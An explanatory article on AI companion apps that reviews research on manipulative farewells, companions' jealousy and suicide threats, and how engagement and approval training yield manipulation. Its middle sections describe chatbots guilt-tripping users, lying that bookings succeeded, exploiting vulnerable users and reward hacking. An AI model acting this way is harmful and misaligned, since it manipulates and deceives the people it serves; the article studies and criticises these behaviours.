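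Curiosity helped explain the extra time, messages and words after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative line, but not the extra time. Angry participants apparently stayed only long enough to rebuke Jessie. The averages in the table fit this account. People wrote about five words per message after the promise of one more thing, often "Sure what is it?" or similar, and about ten after the message in which Jessie grabbed their arm. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect.

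Participants reported these feelings only after the chat, so staying longer may have led them to remember being more curious. A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the fear-of-missing-out line made people curious. It raised average curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but barely changed expected enjoyment.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative line. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of participants were polite to Jessie, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% reacted negatively. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST", after Jessie had refused to let them go.

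Politeness may matter as much as the two feelings the paper emphasizes. It was the most common reaction to every line except the one that used fear of missing out, but the researchers had not included it among the feelings they measured, so they could not test how much of the effect it explains. Many people seem to find it hard to leave a conversation before the other side has finished, even when they are talking to software they have used for only fifteen minutes.

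De Freitas and colleagues ran the second experiment mainly to test whether a longer conversation makes it easier to keep people from leaving. They had 1,160 US adults chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well in both groups. This shows that the tactic can work after only a few minutes of chat, but the difference between 5 and 15 minutes is too small to reveal much about relationships that last for months. The researchers suggest that guilt might work better on people who have become close to a companion.

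### What manipulation costs the company

After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Commenters called the replies "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The reaction prompted De Freitas and colleagues to test whether these tactics could hurt the companies that use them.

In one experiment, 1,137 US adults saw a short exchange from an imaginary app called Companiona. The user said he was leaving, and the character answered with one of the same five lines or with "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. They also rated whether the company should be liable and whether it deserved a lawsuit.

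The pleading ("I exist solely for you") and the restraint (the grabbed arm) had the largest effects. Average intention to quit rose from 46 after the neutral reply to 70 after the pleading and 74 after the restraint. Willingness to criticise the app rose from 35 to 62 and 67, respectively. Pressure to respond had smaller effects on both measures. The fear-of-missing-out line, which held users most effectively, had no significant effect on any measured risk to the firm.

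These opinions come from people who read one message in a made-up chat, and someone attached to a companion may be much more forgiving. The liability ratings are especially hard to interpret because participants gave the company an average of 58 out of 100 even when its character wrote only "Okay. That's all for now".

In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) says that people often put up their guard against heavy-handed guilt. Her guest, De Freitas, adds that they are "not very good at detecting" manipulation through fear of missing out. In his own research, however, participants rated all five lines, including the fear-of-missing-out one, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold it against the company. According to the abstract of a later version of the research, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who perceive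 a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. If that holds up, users who have learned to recognise the trick have some protection from it.

In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advises developers to reconsider these tactics, or at least to think about "maybe only using some of them rather than others". A cynical product manager could read this as advice to drop the tactics that annoy users most and keep the rest, but the apps in the audit had not done this. Emotional neglect and restraint, the two tactics that most annoyed participants, appeared about twice as often as fear of missing out. The companies are therefore unlikely to have carefully tuned their characters' farewells for profit, though they may still have chosen or trained their models in ways that favoured clingy replies.

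### What users with long relationships describe

Participants in these experiments spent at most 25 minutes with Jessie. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with an AI for one month to two years. The researchers found them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted about their relationships. Interviewees who shared parts of their chats chose the excerpts themselves, from moments such as a bedtime conversation.

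Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behavior into three groups and called the first "manufacturing intimacy". Companions often pushed the relationship to a more serious stage. One participant's companion took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Another participant had set up a role-play in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion climbed into his bed. Companions also agreed with users about almost everything. When a woman admitted that she gives up easily, her companion assured her that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began to seek its judgment more often.

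Another woman's relationship began when an AI model added the acknowledgement "Thanks to my human partner" to an essay it had written for her. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, gives an earlier account of what is evidently the same incident, but quotes the line as "thanks to my human romantic partner". The difference matters because "partner" at the end of an essay may just mean a collaborator. If it did, the woman supplied much of the romance herself and the model went along with it. Interviews are good for learning what an exchange meant to someone, but less reliable for establishing exactly who started what.

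The next group, "fostering co-dependency", covers companions that claim to need the user, present themselves as always available, or keep asking for more conversation. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and the companion kept asking whether she meant it. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

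Machines that needed care existed before companion AI. Karpas recalls that people became very attached to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Unlike a Tamagotchi, a companion AI can also ask its users whether they really love it.

Guilt seems to play a part in long relationships, so the failure to find an effect after 15 minutes with Jessie does not rule out one after a year. Hiniker and colleagues quote someone whose companion often begs not to be abandoned. This person sometimes presses the button that replaces the message with a new one, then feels bad for having "erased or ignored what she said". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a conceptual paper by Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), cites research on Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting their companions. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants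 decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed it, but the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision.

Some behaviour in this group looks harmless. One companion told a student to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear about it in the evening, as a parent might. When another participant said she would rather go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it. Chen and Hiniker argue that such promises, together with a follow-up question at the end of nearly every message, make people rely on the companion. That is plausible, but the effect depends on how often the messages come and what else is in the user's life, which a few excerpts cannot show.

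The cases of "violating relational boundaries" are much worse. One woman's Character.AI companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she started calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend". When she visited him, she received notifications asking why she was with a person and not with the companion. Another woman's companion turned every subject into something sexual. When she told it that she disliked this, it said that being sexual was part of its nature. A third woman tried to break up with a companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear. It answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a person, but the reply frightened her so much that she is scared to try another AI relationship.

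Companions also started quarrels. In one role-play, a woman played a student trying to follow a lecture by her companion, who kept fixating on the male student sitting next to her. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments until she won him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, and she said arguing used them up "really fast, and then you have to pay for more".

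The paid quarrel is the clearest link in the interviews between a companion's behaviour and a company's income. However, only one person described it, and the limit would have applied equally to a long, happy conversation. Her account doesn't show that anyone designed the quarrels to make her reach the limit.

Sixteen self-selected participants cannot show how common any of this is, and six of them had their relationships through general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. But the interviews add an account of how the pressure works on someone who has a relationship to lose, whereas the audit records a character's threat only as one entry in a category. One woman had been with her companion for months when it threatened suicide.

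### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

These cases are the basis for Chen and Hiniker's idea of relationship-based deceptive patterns, which are designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. The definition covers not only farewells but any moment when a user comforts, reassures, confides in or makes up with a companion and the product gains at the user's expense.

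Older dark patterns mostly exploit quirks of judgment, such as the tendency to leave a default setting alone, and people would lose little by overcoming them. A clingy companion AI exploits more valuable habits, such as making up after a quarrel or answering when someone says she is hurt, which help people keep their friends. Users could protect themselves by learning to ignore the AI's emotional appeals, but it would be a pity if they also learned to ignore such appeals from people. This is why Chen and Hiniker prefer the term "relationship-based" to "social" or "anthropomorphic".

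The word "deceptive" doesn't fit many of these patterns, which manipulate users without giving them any false belief. Some existed before chatbots could hold a conversation. Chen and Hiniker give the examples of buttons that shame users for declining an offer and on-screen characters that nudge users to do something.

Hiniker and colleagues sort emotional pressure in conversation into seven patterns: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endless coaxing, soliciting care, excessive validation and gaslighting. For each pattern, they name the social impulse it exploits and a way to make money from it. Their evidence comes from romantic relationships, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with Character.AI characters.

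Much of what Hiniker and colleagues write about money is conjecture. Their example of a company charging for a companion that shares "the deepest, darkest secrets of her heart" is plausible but hypothetical. In their example of gaslighting, which they define as making users doubt their own thoughts, someone told a Character.AI character that she disliked her psychiatric medication, and it suggested hiding the pill and pretending to her parents that she had taken it. The reply is dangerous, but it is unclear what the company gained from it. If a pattern has to serve the product, an investigator needs evidence of a benefit as well as a disturbing transcript.

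The definition also requires a judgment about what is in the user's interest. Paying to end a quarrel that the companion started seems clearly against it. A follow-up question about the user's day could be for or against it, and the answer may be different for a student with many friends than for one who talks only to the companion.

### When users write the character or ask for the behaviour

Companies can reply that users often get what they asked for. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character, based on a book character with a mental illness. The woman hadn't read the book. Knox and colleagues note that Character.AI hosts a character called "possessive boyfriend", and a user who chats with it should expect it to object when she leaves. In a romantic role-play, a user may enjoy having the character grab her arm.

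This objection weakens some of the audit's figures. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues picked at random from the popular characters on the screen, some of which may have been designed as jealous lovers. The rates for these three apps therefore measure what people encounter in the catalogue, which partly reflects what other users have written and enjoyed. But the apps themselves displayed these characters to the researchers, and a company that shows a popular character to new users is promoting another person's story as well as storing it.

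The objection does not explain the Replika results. Each Replika test began with a new profile and a single companion, and the simulated user made only small talk, yet 31% of the replies were manipulative. Chatbots can also act jealous when nobody has written them as jealous characters. Knox and colleagues reprint a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he was in love with it and didn't love his wife. They suggest that models may learn such behaviour from the jealous people in their training text, among other possible causes.

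Agreeing to a character also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. One of the stock goodbyes in the audit was "I think I'll log off now". A user who writes this has stepped out of the fiction to say that she is closing the app, and a character that grabs her arm treats it as another line of dialogue. The woman with the suicidal companion had tried to step out in a similar way before the breakup. When the companion wrote that he couldn't control himself because she looked delicious, she typed "Stop. Don't do that. Shut up." and so withdrew whatever consent she had given when she picked him. He apologised and then did it again.

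A harder case is the user who never objects. Knox and colleagues distinguish what people want in the moment from what they want on reflection, and compare some companion design to handing a cigarette to a smoker who would like to quit. A user may choose a possessive boyfriend character, enjoy his jealousy every evening, and still wish she spent less time with him. A company can respect both wishes by letting the character sulk in the story while having the app accept her goodbye the first time she says it.

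## How training for engagement can produce manipulation

A companion product can end up pleading with its users even if nobody at the company wrote a pleading line. The company only has to record which replies kept people talking and then favour similar ones. In 2023, Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, published a method for doing this. The models it used are long out of date, but the method is simple enough to follow step by step, and larger companies have since described more elaborate versions.

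### Chai's method

A language model that runs several times on the same message will draft different replies, some of which hold people's attention better than others. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used this variation in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They first trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. Then, without changing GPT-J again, they trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to score its drafts and choose among them.

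A reward model needs examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues read the ratings off what users did next. Call the user's messages $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the chatbot's replies $r_1, r_2, \dots$. Each reply gets a label:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sends at least } K \text{ more messages after } r_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

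With $K=1$, a reply gets a 1 if the user answers it and a 0 if not. The reward model learns to predict the label from the reply and the conversation so far:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i,\ u_1, \dots, u_i,\ r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

When a live user writes something, the chatbot drafts $N$ replies, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

$$r_i = \underset{r \,\in\, \{r_i^1, \dots, r_i^N\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ R(r)$$

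Engineers call this best-of-N sampling. Chai mostly used four drafts. Using sixteen made conversations about 14% longer, but sixteen drafts cost four times as much to generate, and every extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests on the live app, comparing the method with the same chatbot without a reward model. They report conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in retention, measured as the share of new users still using the app on day 30. These figures come from different tests, and conversations grew by only 17% in the one that produced the retention figure. The paper is also visibly a draft, with "X%" in place of one result, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, which appeared in test after test.

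### A goodbye under this rule

Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot drafts four replies. The replies and their scores are invented to illustrate the rule and don't come from Chai.

| Draft | Score |
|---|---|
| "Good night! Sleep well." | 0.08 |
| "Night. Good luck with the exam tomorrow." | 0.15 |
| "Sweet dreams. Same time tomorrow?" | 0.30 |
| "Wait, before you go, there's something I never told you." | 0.60 |

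The app sends the last message. In the logs that trained the reward model, people tended to answer messages like it, if only to ask what the secret was, and rarely answered a plain good night. This assumption is realistic because, in the experiment with Jessie in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a promise of one more thing drew far more messages than a neutral farewell.

The problem starts with the label, which is 0 for the last reply in every conversation, however happy the user was when she left. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a kind, well-timed goodbye from a reply so dull that it drove her away.

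Choosing among drafts can also make a rare habit common. Suppose the chatbot writes a "before you go" hook in one draft out of ten, and the hook always gets the highest score. A user who says good night receives a hook if at least one of the $N$ drafts contains it. The chance of that is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 10% with one draft, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Irvine and colleagues planned to go further and alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on recent conversations. In the example, retraining would make hooks more common among the drafts, so each round would start from a higher rate than the last.

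Nobody in this story intends to trick anyone, so the hook counts as manipulation on Klenk's account but not on Noggle's.

In the 2025 audit of farewells, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps, so the example doesn't show how its characters actually behave. The company may have changed its method in the two years before the audit. The method may also never have been as bad for goodbyes as the example suggests, because Irvine and colleagues tried other labels. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep a reply instead of pressing the app's button to replace it. In a 30-day test, they compared this label with the original one and with a label that required both events.

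| A reply gets a 1 if the user | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two may not be. The label in the middle row captured most of the retention gain even though it doesn't penalise a plain good night, which hardly anyone would ask the chatbot to rewrite. Apparently a company can retain users quite well by giving them replies they don't want to replace, without counting every ended conversation as a failure. The combined label, which did best on retention, still gives the plain good night a 0.

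### Fifteen generations at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, eight of which it released to the public. The paper openly presents higher engagement as the aim. It quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's line "Mountain identified. Time to climb" and describes engagement as a landscape, with each new version a step uphill.

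Meta tested each public version for seven days, typically giving it to a random 10% of traffic and the existing model to another 10%. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which the average user was active, and engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on the existing model. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions.

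Unlike Chai, Meta did not let user behaviour steer the training directly. Its main reward model learned from trained annotators, who saw two replies and picked the better one. The model assigns each reply a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(\text{annotators prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

matches the choices that annotators made. This is a smaller departure from engagement than it seems, because Meta asked the annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were. But it probably does make a difference for farewells. An annotator comparing two replies at work isn't trying to get to bed, so a hook has less to work on.

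User behaviour influenced training through smaller models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The first prediction is close to Chai's original label. Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples. For a real user's message, its system generated several replies, scored them, and kept the best one to train the next version if its score was high enough. This is best-of-N again, except that the winning reply goes into the training data.

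Nie and colleagues explain why they did not use these signals directly as rewards. A model trained that way learns to raise its score without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups learns to flatter. When a user says goodbye, predicted thumbs-ups would favour a warm send-off, while predicted continuation would favour a reply that keeps the user talking. The model's behaviour depends on how the company weights the two signals, which outsiders rarely know.

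The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. Real engagement was flat in breadth and fell 2.9% in depth. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that people did not like, apparently including using far too many emojis. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

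This safeguard protects the metric, not users. It catches replies that score well but fail to keep users engaged, so a guilt trip that did keep them engaged would pass. To protect users, Meta describes safety classifiers that block unsafe messages and replies, human review of doubtful characters, and adversarial testing before each release. These may catch a threat of suicide, but it is less clear whether they would catch "before you go". *CharacterFlywheel* lists response metrics for length, lists, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, among others, but none of them measures pressure to stay. The paper is therefore excellent evidence that a very large company succeeded in optimising its characters for engagement, but it is not evidence either way about whether they became more manipulative.

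### Hooks as a measure of quality

MiniMax, the company behind Talkie, gives a similar account in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. It says that until mid-2024 it judged new models mainly by A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how much time they spent on it and how many turns their conversations lasted. It also found that models trained directly on such raw signals drifted towards "clickbait" or became monotonous. In response, it had a large team of annotators use the product as stand-ins for customers, cleaned the resulting data statistically and stopped training early.

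Part of MiniMax's quality test penalises replies that offer no "hooks" inviting the user to respond. This is reasonable in a story, because a partner who only describes the scenery leaves the other person nothing to do. But when a user is logging off, the same standard penalises a reply that lets her go. MiniMax also wants its model to notice when two characters have said goodbye and walked apart, and then to skip ahead ("Three hours later...") so that the conversation makes physical sense. This is good storytelling, but it assumes that the goodbye was part of the story and not the user's own.

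Talkie had the second-highest rate of manipulative farewells in the 2025 audit, but there isn't enough evidence to link that rate to the penalty. The penalty is part of an evaluation that mostly covers other problems, such as mixed-up characters and repetitive plots. MiniMax doesn't say how it handles real goodbyes, or whether the audited model had gone through the same test.

### Experiments with simulated users

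Researchers who can't observe the process inside companies have tried to reproduce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs-up, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle.

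Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a ticket booking had gone through when it had failed and they couldn't see the error. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drug use, violence or theft. They rewarded it for agreeing with them, and it learned to encourage these behaviours.

Real clients of a therapist are mostly not like that, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. At 2%, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users, and it behaved properly with everyone else. The arithmetic explains why such a small group matters. If a share $p$ of users is vulnerable, the average reward is

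$$J = (1 - p)\,J_{\text{others}} + p\,J_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

A chatbot that treats all users alike can raise one term only by lowering the other, and with $p$ at 2% it would do best to behave well. If it can tell the groups apart, it can raise the second term without changing the first. Exploiting vulnerable users then raises the total however few of them there are, provided training runs long enough for the chatbot to learn to do it. In the experiment, the chatbot recognised vulnerable users from background notes about them. Companion products are designed to keep similar notes, known as memory.

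The obvious remedies worked badly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the originals. These results are a reason to doubt that a company's safety filter will catch soft pressure on users who want to leave, since filtering out crude threats may lead a chatbot to use politer tactics instead.

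All of this happened in simulation, with users the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore can't show how many real people would reward it, only what a model does if some of them do. Their conversations were also one or two exchanges long. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. This makes the experiment a poor guide to what a model might learn from a year-long relationship.

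A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) described a related experiment in which chatbots competed for an audience. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 personas chose between pairs of these texts, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They then used another model to check the trained models' texts for deception and other harms, and compared the results with those for the original models.

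Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts under both training methods, in one case from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training for approval does not always make a model less honest. El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from before and after training, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of cases. This shows that success with a simulated audience can carry over to humans, but it is weak evidence about companions, because a sales pitch is a single message to a stranger.

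### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case with real users involves ChatGPT, a general assistant. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery among the model's behaviors, along with "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

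The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

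The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. The A/B test was supposed to catch a bad model but favoured this one, presumably because flattery is pleasant for the few days that such a test lasts.

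OpenAI's account is more valuable than another simulation because the company has access to the training data and names the signal it suspects. But OpenAI calls the account an "early assessment", and it concerns several changes at once. Flattery is also a different fault from guilt-tripping someone who wants to leave, and training a model on thumbs-up ratings gives no particular reason to expect guilt-tripping.

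### Other reasons a character might cling

Companies that run companion products optimise for engagement, and in experiments, training on people's approval can teach a model to deceive and manipulate them. Neither fact establishes what caused a particular reply. When a Replika or PolyBuzz character begs a user to stay, there are at least three possible causes other than training for engagement or approval.

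One is the text that the model learned from, which could make it possessive even with no engagement signal involved. Chai trained its chatbot on novels because they made it more captivating, and many novels feature lovers who can't bear to part. Role-play data can also be skewed. MiniMax noticed that "Domineering CEOs" were overrepresented among the characters it used to generate training conversations. This would have pushed its model towards aggressive personalities, so the company started to sample characters more evenly.

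The instructions that define a character are another source of manipulation, since some users write possessive partners on purpose. Meta worked hard to make its model follow such instructions, and the share of replies that broke them fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. This improvement also means that a character written to be clingy will behave that way more reliably. Replika's makers may also have used their own instructions to tell every new companion to be loving and to miss people, but nobody outside the company can read them.

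Models also copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text given to their reward model, so that it could not reward them, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They concluded that the chatbot was copying emoji use from earlier messages and amplifying it. Affectionate pleading could presumably spread in the same way once a user and a character have begun to talk like that.

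Outsiders can't tell from transcripts, however many they have, whether a company trained its model for engagement. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious attempt so far to infer chatbots' rewards from their conversations. It covers about 47,000 turns from Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, and uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would best explain it. When users expressed inner distress, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. An engagement reward would produce such questions, but so would an instruction to be a good listener. Chu and colleagues warn that their method cannot recover what a company trained its model to do. Their estimates for Character.AI are also harder to interpret because they average over many characters written by different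 users.

These explanations are compatible. Best-of-N can only choose among lines the chatbot has drafted, so the first hook has to come from something else. The chatbot might learn it from novels, a character's instructions might make it more frequent, and a reward model might then pick it nearly every time. In that case, engagement training would have made the behaviour more common without having created it.

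A company could measure how much its training contributes by having the same characters answer the same few thousand goodbyes with and without the reward model, then counting the pleas to stay in each set. Meta already does something similar for style. It tracks emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like..." in the replies that its system accepts and rejects, to see whether the selection favours them. It could easily add "don't go" to the list.

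## What the products do to their users

Talking to an AI companion makes many people feel less lonely for a while. Researchers who followed people for two to four weeks found no lasting improvement and no clear harm. In one large trial, however, people became more attached to a chatbot when it acted more like a friend. Reports of serious harm come mostly from surveys, interviews and lawsuits, which make it much harder to tell what caused the harm.

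### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) provides the best evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both conversation groups. It rose by 5 points among people who did nothing, and the 3-point drop after YouTube was not statistically significant.

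This is weak evidence that a companion is as good as a friend, because the human partner was a stranger doing the same small online job and the groups were small, with 54 people talking to the companion and 46 to a person. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, though the results held when they included them.

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average. But the group without a companion also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day, and the regression estimates imply that companion users' loneliness before each chat fell at almost the same rate. The relief from each chat apparently wore off by the next day. The abstract of the published version,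 *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls the reductions "momentary".

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that an ordinary AI assistant relieved loneliness only slightly, and that an AI companion worked better because its friendly, caring manner made people feel heard. Warmth therefore helps the user as well as the company. Feeling less lonely after fifteen minutes of conversation is a real benefit, even if the user is lonely again the next evening.

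### Two to four weeks

Four longer trials tested for lasting effects. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had first-year students chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student, or write a one-sentence daily journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the size of the effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games such as Wordle.

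The other two trials gave every participant a chatbot and varied the kind of interaction. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship.

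| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks, daily | Chatbot, another student or journal | Loneliness down about 2%, 9% and 2% respectively |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 155 of whom finished | 3 weeks, 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
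| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; three kinds of conversation | No significant effect of any assigned condition |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Chatbots that seek or avoid a relationship | Emotional health 0.00 and social health +0.04 standard deviations, neither significant |

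The student trial is the only one of the four in which any intervention reduced loneliness more than its comparison did, and that intervention was texting with another student. The partners weren't complete strangers, though. Metko notes in a summary of the research that the human pairs met in person before they started texting. They were also in their first term at the same university, so a texting partner could become a friend to have lunch with. Sam, the chatbot, could not. That is a fair point against chatbots, but it isn't really evidence about the effects of texting.

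Sam did reduce students' negative mood compared with journaling, and UBC warns against reading the results as evidence that chatbots are harmful. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return that empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, a companion that asks users to look after it, which her trial did not test, might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, but asking for care is also one of the tactics that critics object to most.

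Guingrich and Graziano tested an actual companion product, Replika. After one and two weeks, its users wanted company and support somewhat more than people playing word games, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Four weeks later, only 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had carried on with Replika, compared with 62% for the word games. The average person who is paid to try Replika evidently doesn't form a lasting habit, but a minority might, and the people who seek out a companion may be quite different.

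The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in emotional health between people given a warm chatbot and those given a cold one. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month, with a margin of error from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. This result doesn't show how having a chatbot compares with having none.

An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If one user in a thousand were seriously harmed, a trial of 2,000 people would include about two such users, and the average would hardly change. Ethical trials also monitor participants and step in when someone is in trouble, which a companion app may not do. The trials used models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer companions may be better at comforting users, making them attached, or both.

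### Heavy users and isolated users

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse on measures of loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The conditions the researchers assigned produced no clear pattern. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations with heavier use were small. These associations also don't establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because people going through a lonely period have more reason to use a chatbot.

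The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, and people who felt more isolated tended to increase their use.

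However, the study measured emotional isolation with a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and isolation.

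Isolated people who use companions intensively are usually thought to be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social contacts turn to a companion and then see other people even less. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. In the Replika trial, the 31 more vulnerable participants did not report a greater impact on their social lives than the other 47, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

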